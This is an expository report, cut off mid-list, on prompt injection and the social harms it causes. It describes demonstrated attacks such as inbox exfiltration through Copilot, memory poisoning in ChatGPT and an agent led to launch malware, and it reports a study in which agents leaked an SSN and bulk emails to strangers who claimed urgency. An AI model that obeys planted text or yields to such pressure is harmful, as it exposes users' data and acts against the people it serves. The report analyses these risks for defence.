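# AI security as a socio-technical problem: how flaws such as prompt injection cause discrimination, loss of trust and other social harms

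## What prompt injection is and why it persists

AI security is the work of protecting artificial-intelligence systems from people who try to make them misbehave. Traditionally it concerns software, which includes the model, the program around it and the data passing through both. A socio-technical view treats the model, the people who use it or whom it judges, and the organisation that deploys it as one system, so it covers a technical flaw's effects on people as well as on software. Prompt injection is a useful example because its effects can be traced through that whole system. It consists of text that a language model should treat as data but that steers the model as an instruction or otherwise corrupts its task. The feared consequences range from lost job opportunities to misplaced trust, and they all begin with a peculiarity in how language models receive text.

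Rehberger (2024) credits the discovery of prompt injection to the firm Preamble, which reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022. Rehberger is a security researcher, and the paper, *Trust No AI*, catalogues attacks he demonstrated against commercial products. Simon Willison, a programmer and writer, named the flaw later that year. By the end of 2025 OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, had ranked it first among risks to applications built on language models. That December David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), doubted in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that anyone would ever fully fix it.

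### One sequence of tokens

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted to numbers, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. Software around the model picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again until the answer is complete. This loop produces prose, and it can also produce commands to search a mailbox or send a file if the developer has connected the model to such tools.

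In an ordinary application the sequence has several authors. The developer has written standing instructions (d), the user types a request (u), and the program fetches outside material (m), say a web page or an email. The application joins them end to end, and the model computes

$$P(\text{next token} \mid d, u, m).$$

Everything to the right of the bar conditions the result, and all of it enters as tokens. Developers put markers between the parts, and training makes a model give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the weighting is a learned tendency, so no step in the calculation stops the email from acting as a command. A developer cannot cut off the email's influence either, because a model cannot summarise an email that does not affect its output. The developer wants the email to shape the content of the answer but not the choice of task, and only statistical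 regularities from training separate those two kinds of influence.

A developer instructs an email assistant to summarise incoming mail in two sentences, and the user asks it what is new. In one message, a colleague gives the time of Thursday's meeting and, below the signature, asks any automatic assistant to end its summary with a line about cheese. The application puts the developer's instruction, the user's question and the whole message into one sequence. The most likely continuation may well be the meeting time followed by a line about cheese, because the model has been trained to comply with requests. The colleague has then set part of the assistant's task without ever having had access to it. If the colleague had written the request in white text on a white background, the user would not have seen it, but it would still have been in the sequence.

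Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, because the text arrives through outside material. In direct injection, the attacker is the person typing to the system, such as a customer who tries to make a shop's chatbot disclose its developer's instructions. A direct attacker works against the developer, whereas an indirect attack usually harms the user, who may never learn that there was an attacker. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a command in a résumé. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, adds the case of instructions inside an image attached to an email, where the attacker hopes that developers have protected image processing less carefully.

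Planted text can do harm without giving a command. If the colleague had hidden a sentence with the wrong room number, the user would have read it in the summary and gone to the wrong room. This is data injection, as opposed to instruction injection, and filters that look for commands miss it because it contains none.

People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. A jailbreak tries to make a model drop the safety rules its maker trained into it, typically because a user wants forbidden content, and often through role-play or layered requests. An injection replaces a task that someone else set with the attacker's own, which may be harmless, such as writing a line about cheese. The same piece of text can be both. *AI Insights* also distinguishes the two by aim, but it describes jailbreaking as "gaining access to the model's internal workings", which is imprecise because a successful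 jailbreak produces forbidden output without giving access to the internals.

### From a weakness to a harm

Vulnerability, attack, failure and harm mean different things in this report. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can use. Here it is the missing boundary inside the sequence, which exists whether or not anyone exploits it. An attack is an attempt to exploit that weakness, such as sending the message. A failure occurs when the system departs from what its legitimate operators intend. A harm is a setback to someone's interests. The cheese summary is a failure that harms nobody, and many attacks produce no failure. Published success rates count failures, but they do not show how many of those failures would have hurt anyone, or whom.

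Security engineers traditionally sort failures by the property the system loses: confidentiality (private information stays private), integrity (nobody has altered the data or output without authorization) or availability (the system works when people need it). Rehberger found that prompt injection can break each of these in commercial products.

In the confidentiality case, a researcher found in February 2024 that a phishing email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software, search the recipient's inbox for sensitive material. Copilot would then encode the material in invisible characters inside a link, and clicking the link would have sent it to the attacker's server. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024. A flaw in ChatGPT could affect each victim for longer. An attacker could plant text on a web page that added instructions to ChatGPT's long-term memory,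 and every later conversation would then leak to an outside server.

Prompt injection can also compromise integrity. Rehberger planted text in a Google Docs document that made the built-in AI feature produce a scam message when a user asked for a summary. The message urged the user to ring a telephone number. Google received the report in June 2023 and had not resolved the issue when *Trust No AI* appeared eighteen months later. Attacks on availability can be very simple. Text in an email made Copilot refuse to summarise that email, and a false entry in ChatGPT's memory made it refuse to answer anything further. *AI Insights* lists a financial variant called "denial of wallet", in which an attacker makes a system consume so many tokens that its operator can no longer afford to run it.

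Most of the social consequences of prompt injection come from violations of integrity. Language models make mistakes without any attacker, so a user who sees a false summary cannot easily tell sabotage from ordinary error. Rehberger also classes bias and unfairness as integrity problems, in one sentence and without a worked example, but another of the demonstrations shows how prompt injection might cause them. Copilot has access to the user's name, job title and manager, so an attacker can write one email that takes effect only when a particular person opens it, or that gives different readers different information.

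### SQL injection and the confused deputy

Programmers have encountered this mixing of data and commands before in SQL, the language many applications use to query their databases. If a website inserts a visitor's search text directly into an SQL query, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can make the database run it, perhaps reading or altering every record. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a fixed command with an empty slot and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill it, so the database never interprets that text as SQL.

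David C regards the resemblance to SQL injection as dangerous because it leads experienced engineers to look for a counterpart to the parameterised query. A language model only predicts the next token and has no separate slot for untrusted text. Rehberger had come to the same view a year earlier, noting that developers can get precise guidance for preventing SQL injection but that none exists for prompt injection. The comparison is accurate about the cause, since in both cases an application's developer has joined trusted and untrusted text, but misleading about the remedy. David C concludes that it is "very possible" that developers will never mitigate prompt injection as fully as they can SQL injection. That judgement applies to models as engineers build them now, and would not cover a design that carried commands and data through separate channels.

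David C prefers to compare prompt injection to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with low privileges induces a program with high privileges to misuse them. The program is like a clerk with keys to every office who opens doors for anyone holding an official-looking note. Engineers can repair conventional software that has this flaw, for instance by making it check on whose authority each request comes, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". An organisation should therefore assume that somebody will eventually confuse the model, work out beforehand how much damage that could do, and keep language models out of any job where it cannot bear the remaining risk.

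David C fears that generative AI will repeat the history of SQL injection. Researchers described that flaw in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when websites everywhere depended on SQL and few were protected. It took about a decade of breaches to produce safer defaults. Companies are now building generative AI into most of their applications. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025), OpenAI warned that prompt injection attacks were unlikely to disappear soon, even as it strengthened the defences of its browser agent.

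### What the defences leave open

The simplest defence is to tell the model which part of the sequence came from outside. Developers wrap outside text, such as an email, in tags or transform it in some recognisable way, and David C cites Microsoft research in which such marking made injection harder. But the tags are only a hint in the same sequence as everything else, and a model that usually follows them can still fail to.

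Developers also train the model itself to resist prompt injection. They reward it for ranking the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything in outside material (an "instruction hierarchy"), and they train it on attacks that have worked before. OpenAI did the second for its Atlas browser after its own testers found a new class of attack. The weakness of this method is that it depends on the supply of attacks to train on. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment by researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then retrained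 one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attacks that neither had been trained on.

The copy with more practice did worse. At its weakest, it gave way in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The sample was small, and the team had chosen tasks that simple attacks could already break, but the pattern recurred in three of the four setups. The researchers' partial explanation is that an attack tool keeps rewording a trick once it works. Both tools had checks to enforce variety, but the checks measured differences in wording, so a tool could pass them by adding capital letters and irrelevant text. Thousands of training examples may therefore contain only a few techniques. A vendor's claim to have hardened a product against thousands of attacks means little unless buyers know how many different techniques those attacks used.

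Detectors work outside the main model, scanning incoming material and blocking whatever looks like an injection. David C is particularly wary of filters that search for known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase without limit. Even a correct detection can disrupt the user's work. Zorz notes that a tool such as PromptGuard discards the suspect email, which may leave the user's task unfinished. In that case, an attacker who wanted to falsify the summary has still prevented it, and an attack on integrity becomes a loss of availability. Hardened agents can cause the same problem if they have learned to stop working at any sign of suspicious data. To avoid this, the university team used a system called PIPETTE to train its own agents to check before each action whether it serves the user's request. The resulting version of Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, slightly more than the original's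 61.86%.

The last family of defenses accepts that the model can be confused and limits what the surrounding system may do. David C puts most weight on this approach, particularly on safeguards in ordinary software that behave the same way every time. The simplest rule, from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges. A stranger should not be able to send mail from the user's account, so neither should an assistant that is processing a stranger's email. Rehberger's test of Claude Computer Use, an Anthropic agent that operates a whole computer, shows the need for such limits, because a single web page was enough to make the agent download and launch malware. Some developers have the user confirm each consequential action, as happened after Rehberger showed that an attacker could steal a ChatGPT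 user's email through a plug-in. Logging also helps, because attackers usually need several tries and their failed tool calls leave traces.

These limits make an assistant less useful, since it can do less with a stranger's email. They also restrict only the assistant's actions, not the text it produces. An assistant needs no privileged tool to write a misleading summary or give an applicant a lower score, and the person who reads the output is the one who acts on it. Rehberger found every vendor using the same measure against this kind of failure, a notice that AI makes mistakes, which leaves the user to deal with the problem.

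### How often attacks succeed

The success rate of prompt injection depends on the model, the setting and the attacker, and changing one of these can raise it from zero to more than half. A clear example comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety and capability document published with the model. VentureBeat reported in 2026 that attacks in a constrained coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the same model used a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

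If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of twenty attempts would succeed in about 98% of cases, but even two hundred attempts reached only 78.6%. The test scenarios must therefore have differed widely, with attacks succeeding early in some and never in roughly a fifth. (The two final figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so the test may have been small.) For most defenders, the rate after two hundred attempts is the relevant one, because a person who can send one email can generally send two hundred.

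Later models resist prompt injection better. Citing the system card, the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) reported that attacks in coding had a success rate of 0.41% against Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against the earlier Opus 4.8. The attacker was adaptive, meaning it revised its attacks based on what had failed, and it had 200 attempts per scenario. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported gains over Opus 4.8 in coding, computer use and browser use. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

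Readers have interpreted these documents differently. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argued that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injection, and that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Yet Anthropic announced that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an external benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. On coding and computer-use tests, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between two predecessors, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 beat Opus 4.8 in coding, so it presumably trailed Mythos Preview there. Both accounts can be true, because whether Mythos 5 improved depends on the test.

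In OpenAI's tests, prompt injection succeeded more often when it was indirect, arriving through tools and outside content, than when it was direct. In August, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that an automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attempts and, on average, 3.77% of indirect ones. In October, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust against direct injection and 97.13% robust against indirect injection, which leaves failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%. If OpenAI's tests were the same for both models, the direct failure rate fell by about 80% within about two months, while the indirect rate fell by only about 24%. The indirect rate matters for agents that handle text from strangers, because a million hostile messages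 of the tested kind would lead to 28,700 failures.

The university experiment tested defenses independently of the companies, on much smaller models. Ready-made attacks on agents trained with PIPETTE succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, a public set of everyday agent tasks. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries broke up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. Those tasks were also harder to defend, so the gap is not due to persistence alone. Still, a buyer who saw only the AgentDojo result would have a poor idea of how often persistent attackers succeed on harder tasks.

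All these rates come from tests, and most of the cases in *Trust No AI* are a researcher's demonstrations, reported to the vendors. Criminal use of the technique is harder to measure. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average. Such an average presupposes real incidents with losses, but it doesn't show how many there were or whether criminals were responsible. Cross also points to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot catalogued in 2025, through which an indirect injection could extract data without any action by the user, whereas the Copilot flaw of the year before had required a click.

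## What it means to call AI security socio-technical

Success rates like these measure how a model performs in a test, and they change with what engineers build around it, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed. People who call AI security socio-technical also consider the people and organisation around the model, because they believe nobody can work out how the whole system will behave from any one part.

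The label covers three separate claims. The first is that people are part of the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker can get in or gain influence. It is often easier to persuade a clerk to reveal a password than to guess it. The second is that security is a property of the whole arrangement, so nobody can call a model secure without saying how an organisation uses it. The third and boldest is that what counts as secure, and for whom, is partly a social question, which engineers cannot settle by measuring the system more carefully. Each claim needs its own evidence. The oldest evidence comes from coal mining and supports the second claim.

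### Coal faces and passwords

In 1949 Britain's newly nationalised coal industry was mechanising, but productivity was not keeping pace, and absence among miners averaged 20%. The Tavistock Institute, a London research body that studied how groups work, had funds to look for better working practices. In *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, Trist (1981) recalls that Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, revisited his old colliery in Yorkshire and reported an unusual seam where men worked in small groups, swapped jobs and shifts, and largely supervised themselves. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanisation had brought the "longwall" system, in which each man did one task along a long coal face and supervisors coordinated the work.

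Trist and Bamforth's 1951 article on longwall coal mining explored how a new technology broke up the miners' social structure, according to Talking About Organizations' *Sociotechnical Systems*. The coal board's regional managers would not let them continue their research at a successful seam and objected to any mention of it in print, for fear of raising hopes elsewhere. Trist and Bamforth therefore couldn't document the alternative to the harmful arrangement they described. Trist concluded more generally that a workplace consists of people and equipment together, and that output and job satisfaction depend on how well the two fit.

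In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues later compared two coal faces in the same seam, at neighbouring pits, with the same cutting technology. On one face, 38 men worked in 14 groups, each with its own task and pay. Cuttermen earned by the yard, so they did not mind leaving coal behind for the fillers to dig out. Fillers earned by the ton and cared little whether their roof supports would hamper the next shift. Work that one group made for another took up about a quarter of the time at the face. On the other face, 41 men shared their pay equally, rotated among the tasks and started the next job whenever they finished early.

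| | 14 separate groups | One self-managing team |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts missed through absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Work cycles behind schedule | 69% | 5% |
| Output as a share of estimated potential | 67% | 95% |

Two faces are a small sample, and the team differed in pay as well as organisation, since 42% of its members' potential earnings depended on joint output. Pay is a social arrangement too, but this makes it hard to say which social difference mattered most. The haulage complicates the comparison more, because it worked less well on the face with separate groups, partly because it was no longer adequate for the seam, and the 67% figure doesn't adjust for this. Even so, the gap is wide for two faces with the same machines. A cutterman could meet his own target and still put the whole face behind schedule, so a manager who checked each job separately could have missed the fault.

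Adams and Sasse (1999), in *Users Are Not the Enemy*, found a similar fault in office computing, where security departments tended to regard staff as careless. The study drew on 139 responses to an online questionnaire, about half from one technology company, and interviews with 30 people at that company and a construction firm. Half of the respondents wrote their passwords down. The other half left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher.

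Many employees blamed the rules. People who had to change a password every month wrote it on a slip of paper, or used a series such as name1, name2 and name3. The monthly changes were meant to limit the damage from a stolen password, but they made passwords easier to steal. Security staff saw more carelessness and responded with stricter rules, which took more effort to follow. Because Adams and Sasse relied on people's own accounts, they could show how the rules changed behaviour but not how many break-ins followed.

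People were part of the attack surface in these companies, and the strength of a password scheme depended on the working habits around it. But Adams and Sasse did not ask who should decide what needs protecting. Without guidance, employees rated personnel files and email as more sensitive than customer databases and financial data. Adams and Sasse treated this as a gap in knowledge that better communication would close. One could also read it as a disagreement, since the staff cared most about information that could hurt individuals, while the company had its own commercial secrets to protect.

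### Secure for whom

In *Walking the line*, Coles-Kemp and Hansen examine that kind of disagreement through the example of a granddaughter who does her grandmother's online banking with the grandmother's own login. The example came from a British research project that collected accounts of everyday security from families and from people whom designers of digital services tend to overlook. Coles-Kemp and Hansen tried to express the situation in three standard models of access control, the rules that determine who may see or do what on a computer.

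The Bell–LaPadula model comes from classified military systems. It gives every file a level of secrecy and every user a clearance, and stops people from reading above their level or writing below it. Under this model, the grandmother could keep one login for shared activities and another for private ones, if she could manage several digital identities. Role-based access control would let her switch between a "sharing" role and a "private" role, which is more convenient but rests on the same idea of security. Under the Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman model, she could lend her granddaughter particular rights for a while without giving away her password, but no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary system of this kind is secure.

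Coles-Kemp and Hansen argue that all three models leave out the possibility that the grandmother wants to hand over the password itself, because doing so strengthens a relationship on which her care depends. They distinguish between protection from harm and the freedom to pursue one's well-being, and say that security designers have mostly attended to protection. A bank's engineer could fairly answer that lending limited rights would get the grandmother much the same help at lower risk, and that the granddaughter might turn out to be a thief. Coles-Kemp and Hansen grant that the granddaughter's position can be supportive or abusive, and they do not measure how often sharing ends well. But even if engineers work out what each design exposes, they still have to decide whether the bank's losses or the grandmother's independence should count for more.

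Coles-Kemp (2020), in *Inclusive Security*, questions the common assumption that protecting technology also protects people. Someone short of money may lack the documents that a bank demands as proof of identity, ask a relative for help and end up more exposed to misuse, even though the identity check worked as intended. Parkin and Chua (2022), in *A cyber-risk framework for coordination of the prevention and preservation of behaviours*, explain that such harm is hard to avoid because attackers and legitimate users often do the same things on the same systems. For example, an American city government recovering from a ransomware attack tried to register temporary email addresses quickly, and its providers' systems blocked it because spammers do the same.

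The system's owner can miss harms of this kind, since they may affect few people, and some of those people leave. Parkin and Chua therefore recommend that risk managers list legitimate activities as assets to protect, alongside data and machines. This is a modest, practical way to treat security as partly a social question. Risk managers can do it without a theory of well-being, by asking users what a new control would prevent them from doing.

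In *Entanglements and Exploits*, Goerzen, Watkins and Lim (2019) proposed a larger change with a framework called "sociotechnical security". They wrote about social media, where attackers exploit the ties between a platform's software and the communities that use it. Older frameworks aim to protect a bounded computer system or a state, and Goerzen and his colleagues wanted to protect communities as well. They described the paper as exploratory. It offers a way to analyse threats, but it is not evidence that the analysis prevents them.

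Some researchers in this area are open about the values that guide their work. In *Human-Centered Threat Modeling in Practice* (2025), researchers who study threats from the standpoint of the people affected report that care, justice, autonomy and safety shape what they choose to study. Although a critic may see this as bias, a company that protects its customer database before it considers its job applicants has also chosen whose interests come first, usually without writing that choice down.

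### The same request from two employees

A case adapted from an audit of AI hiring tools tests all three claims. A company uses a language model to screen applicants for a job that requires a degree. Someone sends the system a message asking it to waive the requirement for a certain candidate. The message is a valid exception if it comes from the hiring manager, but an attack if it comes from a colleague who has no say over the vacancy and wants to help a friend.

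A filter that sees only the text has no basis for treating the two messages differently. Suppose that a share *q* of such messages comes from people with the authority to send them. A filter that lets everything through is wrong about the rest, and one that blocks everything is wrong about the valid requests, so the lowest error rate that any text-only filter can expect is

$$\min(q,\; 1-q).$$

If nine in ten requests are valid, the filter is most accurate when it lets them all through. It is then right 90% of the time but stops no attacks. A larger model or more training would not help, because the text does not contain the missing information.

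The company can supply that information with ordinary software that verifies who sent the message and looks up whether that person may waive requirements for that vacancy. Adding the sender's name to the text would not be enough, since an impostor can type a name. Somebody also has to keep the permissions up to date. If a manager changes jobs and nobody removes their permission, they can still waive requirements, and the system becomes less secure without any change to the model.

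So the dishonest colleague belongs to the attack surface, and the defence depends on the arrangement. Whether the case also shows that security is a social question is much less clear. An applicant who has the degree and loses the job to the manager's favourite may see little difference between the valid exception and the attack. A traditional security officer would reply that security means enforcing the company's rules, and that anyone who thinks the rules unfair should take it up with the company or an employment lawyer. That officer can train staff to spot impostors, check every sender's authority and reject the wider claim without contradiction. Many specialists seem to work this way. Coles-Kemp and Hansen complain that security models which include people typically do so only to ask whether their actions help or hinder the protection of data. (Whether public agencies should take the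 wider view is a separate dispute.)

The same flaw can also do more or less harm depending on what the model has access to. If an attacker makes an email assistant end its summary with a line about cheese, that is a nuisance. If the same model can also run commands and use its owner's passwords, the owner could lose every file on the computer. Access can vary widely even within one product, such as OpenClaw, free software that turns a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, memory and messaging. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) points out that an OpenClaw agent running on a personal computer can by default reach all the files, credentials and services on it. If the agent runs on a separate machine, the owner can choose which services it can reach.

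Whether an attack is merely a nuisance depends on whom it affects. If an attacker makes a benefits office's chatbot give the wrong deadline, the office has one more error to correct, but a claimant may lose a month's income. *SoK* (2021), a review of 85 papers on people at particular risk online, identifies ten circumstances that make digital threats or the resulting harms worse, including stigma and access to a sensitive resource. The traditional security officer can accept these as facts about harm, but rejects letting them help define what "secure" means.

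Both cases support an argument for the claim that security belongs to the whole arrangement:

1. A system is secure to the extent that people without the proper authority cannot make it act against the interests it is meant to protect.
2. Whether they can depends on how the system establishes who has authority, and on what its actions can affect.
3. Those things vary between deployments, because organisations differ in their rules, in the tools they connect and in what their staff do with the output.
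4. Two deployments can therefore contain an identical model and differ in how secure they are, so the model alone does not determine security.

The argument depends mostly on the definition in the first step. A developer could instead define a model's security as the share of planted instructions it ignores in a standard test, which would make security a property of the model. A buyer could use that number to compare models, but not to determine whether a particular hiring system is safe to switch on.

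The third step also combines technical and social differences. Tools and permissions are software, and engineers already know that they matter without any help from sociology. Only the rules and the behaviour of staff make the arrangement social as well as technical, and for those the argument relies on evidence like that from the coal faces and the password study. The model still matters, because in a given deployment a model that resists more attacks makes the system safer. But the argument rules out a security certificate that stays valid wherever the model is deployed.

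### Agents misled by social cues

Staff in an office judge authority partly by social cues, such as a confident tone or a claim of urgency. Shapira and colleagues examined what happens when AI agents face the same cues. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. Four of the six named agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, and the researchers tried to break the agents in any way they could think of, often by approaching them as strangers.

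Many of the successful attacks resembled confidence tricks. The agents did most of what strangers asked, as long as the request did not look harmful. One researcher said a request was urgent and obtained a list of 124 emails, most of which had nothing to do with that researcher. An agent refused to give out a Social Security number but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole email instead. Another agent had published researchers' names without their consent, and one researcher used this to demand amends, rejecting each offer as insufficient. The agent kept offering more until it promised to leave the server.

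Cautious agents could also make mistakes. A researcher posing as the owner of two agents told them that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents rightly refused to believe it, but they confirmed their view by asking one of the supposedly stolen accounts, which the impostor would have controlled if the warning had been true.

Shapira and colleagues attribute much of this to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a reliable representation of whom the agent serves, whom its actions might affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, agents tend to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, most recently or most coercively. Their instructions name an owner, but the model receives that name as text it cannot verify. The hiring system likewise cannot verify the request for a waiver. The findings also complicate the idea that people are the weak point in security, since urgency and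 guilt can now influence software too. Training staff to resist such pressure does not protect a company's agents from it.

The study shows that these failures can happen but does not estimate how often they do. Shapira and colleagues looked for counterexamples, gave the agents very few restrictions, and used early-stage software in which scheduled tasks often failed to run. Some attacks failed. One agent refused to forge an email's sender address however the researcher reframed the request, and another refused to alter stored messages.

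In one episode, a researcher asked both Claude-based agents to move a file. One refused and the other complied, although they ran on the same model. They later discussed their decisions in a shared chat channel, and the agent that had complied adopted the stricter policy. This is a single episode, and chance may explain why the agents first responded differently. Still, it fits the claim about whole arrangements, because a conversation preceded the policy change and the underlying model stayed the same.

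### When the word is worth using

A critic can object that the word "socio-technical" distinguishes nothing because it applies to every object that people make and use. For example, people design kettles, companies sell them and regulators set standards for the plugs.

Trist's answer was that "not all social systems are socio-technical". Following his colleague Emery, he reserved the term for organisations that depend directly on equipment for their output, such as mines. He excluded organisations concerned mainly with values, norms or the distribution of power, even if they also use some technology, and he regarded hospitals as a mixture. This boundary is in the wrong place for AI security, because an organisation that relies on AI to screen applicants or answer the public will nearly always fall inside it.

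A more useful test is whether the label changes a prediction or a decision. An engineer who compared only the cutting machines on the two coal faces would have wrongly predicted similar results. Someone who considers only the damage from a stolen password would recommend frequent password changes, but Adams and Sasse concluded that requiring them weakens password security overall. They also found that many users mistook their user IDs for extra passwords to memorise, so the technology company decided to give people with many passwords a single sign-on. In the hiring case, applying the label means spending money on checking the sender's authority instead of on a better text filter.

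Calling a flaw socio-technical does not always help people explain or repair it. Suppose an image viewer contains a coding error that lets a specially made file run commands. The repair is the same whoever uses the program, so the term does not help anyone make it. Nor does the term help explain why a language model mixes instructions with data. It would be useful, however, for explaining why half the hospitals in a region had not installed the image viewer's repair.

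The test can also reduce the number of terms the field uses. In *The Missing Variable*, Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025) propose adding a socio-technical term to the standard formula for risk, and they take five attributes of socio-technical systems from a textbook. They apply the idea to a facility for bunkering liquid hydrogen, where an AI system warns operators if leaking gas is likely to reach a flammable concentration within 200 seconds.

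*Interdependence* means that the system's behaviour comes from interactions between people and technology, as when an AI alert prompts an operator to act. It is the most useful attribute because it gives evaluators a reason to test the model and its operators together, since good results for each alone may not carry over to the pair.

*Non-linearity* means that effects are out of proportion to their causes. In Flehmig and colleagues' example, a minor sensor fault and an operator's slight doubt combine to make the operator ignore a critical warning. A team that repairs flaws in order of their separate severity may therefore leave a dangerous pair in place. To prevent this, someone has to identify the specific pair, which takes more than knowing that small causes can have large effects.

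*Emergence* has a similar weakness. It refers to unanticipated behaviour that arises from the interaction of a system's parts, so the term alone doesn't help anyone predict a particular behaviour. The example from Flehmig and colleagues is more informative. A highly reliable AI system, combined with untrained and inattentive operators, can produce a culture of complacency. This suggests a testable hypothesis, that making the AI more reliable makes human checking worse.

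*Complexity*, the state of having many connected parts with feedback loops, adds the least. Almost any organisation is complex in this sense, and counting the parts changes no decision. The feedback loops are worth keeping because they explain how strict password rules and careless habits can reinforce each other, but anyone who studies interdependence closely over time will find them anyway.

*Adaptability*, in Flehmig and colleagues' list, means the capacity to adjust, for instance by retraining operators when regulations change. Well-run facilities have more of it than badly run ones. It is much more important in security than in hydrogen safety because attackers, unlike leaking gas, study the defences against them, and employees find ways around rules that obstruct their work. A defence may therefore perform worse after a year in use than it did in testing, even if nobody has changed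 the model, so an organisation has to keep repeating its tests.

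## How a technical flaw leads to harm: direct and indirect chains

Even repeated testing only gives a count of failures. Finding out who gets hurt requires tracing each failure's effects beyond the software. In *AI Security Map* (2025), Kato, Hasegawa and colleagues at KDDI Research, the research arm of a Japanese telecoms company, tried to do this for AI security as a whole. They read papers and guidelines, sorted attacks by the property each one damages, and listed the effects on people that might follow.

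### Two halves and four affected parties

The first half of the map lists nine properties that an AI system should have. Three are classic (confidentiality, integrity and availability), and the others are explainability, output fairness, safety, accuracy, controllability and trustworthiness. Kato and colleagues found 13 ways that a breach of a classic property can harm a system, five for confidentiality and four each for integrity and availability. Each of the other six properties has a single entry, and a loss of integrity can cause all six.

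They conclude that integrity is the most influential property. This follows partly from their definition, which requires that "the AI outputs are as expected". Nobody expects unfair, unsafe or inaccurate output, so almost any failure counts as a loss of integrity. Under the traditional definition, only unauthorised alteration counts, so a model that learned a bias from its training data has kept its integrity, however unfair its output.

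The second half of the map sorts 36 negative impacts on people into 20 categories, such as privacy, disinformation and medical care. Kato and colleagues divide these impacts among four parties. They call users "consumers" and people who do not use the system "non-consumers".

| Affected party | Impacts | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 12 | Discriminatory output, misinformation, financial harm |
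| Non-users | 13 | Leaks of personal information, manipulated decisions |
| Society | 9 | Damage to medical care or critical infrastructure |
| Providers of AI systems | 2 | Lost reputation, financial harm |

The totals include repeats, so the 36 entries contain only 31 different descriptions. For example, "Using AI for cyber attacks" appears under both non-users and society, and unethical output appears under three parties. Non-users have the most entries partly because Kato and colleagues list four privacy entries for them and only one for users, so the higher count does not mean that non-users suffer most.

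Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, proposed a rival scheme with three layers. Intrinsic security concerns the model itself, such as whether it resists hostile input. Derivative security concerns harms that arise when models are put to use, such as privacy leaks and misuse. Ethical security covers rights and responsibilities that nobody can settle by modifying one model. The two schemes classify bias differently. Jiang and colleagues put it in the derivative layer, even if it began in the training data, because it harms people when the model is used. Kato and colleagues list it twice, as unfair output from the system and as unfairness to a person. Listing it twice is more useful for tracing how a flaw leads to harm, because a biased score and a lost job are different events and the first can happen without the second.

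### From an injection to a distorted decision

Prompt injection appears under three of the nine properties. Under confidentiality, it can leak personal information, which Kato and colleagues connect to five headings, including privacy and psychological harm. Under integrity, it can produce harmful responses, which they connect to six headings, including disinformation and fairness to users. Under controllability, it can cause output or behaviour that administrators did not intend, which they connect to twelve headings, from physical harm to the economy. They mention indirect injection only under controllability.

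These entries connect prompt injection to 15 of the 20 headings. A risk manager could use them as a checklist, but because one attack can lead to so many outcomes, the list doesn't help in deciding which to prevent first. The list is also incomplete. The availability entries concern misclassification, declining accuracy, output manipulated under specific conditions and exhausted computing resources. None clearly covers the planted email that made Microsoft's Copilot refuse to summarise it.

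Kato and colleagues describe two kinds of chain through which a compromised system harms people. In a direct chain, the loss of a system property harms someone in one step, as when a breach of confidentiality exposes private facts. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, an article on health systems, gives the hypothetical example of an attacker who makes a poorly secured model list every patient diagnosed with HIV. The harm is complete once the attacker has read the list. It doesn't depend on anything the patients believe or do, and they may never have used the model.

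An indirect chain has several steps, at least one of which usually depends on how people behave. Kato and colleagues' example begins with prompt injection and ends with harm to people who never used the system. Suppose a local news site uses a language model to summarise press releases, and somebody hides an instruction in one of them.

1. *Integrity.* The hidden instruction alters the summary.
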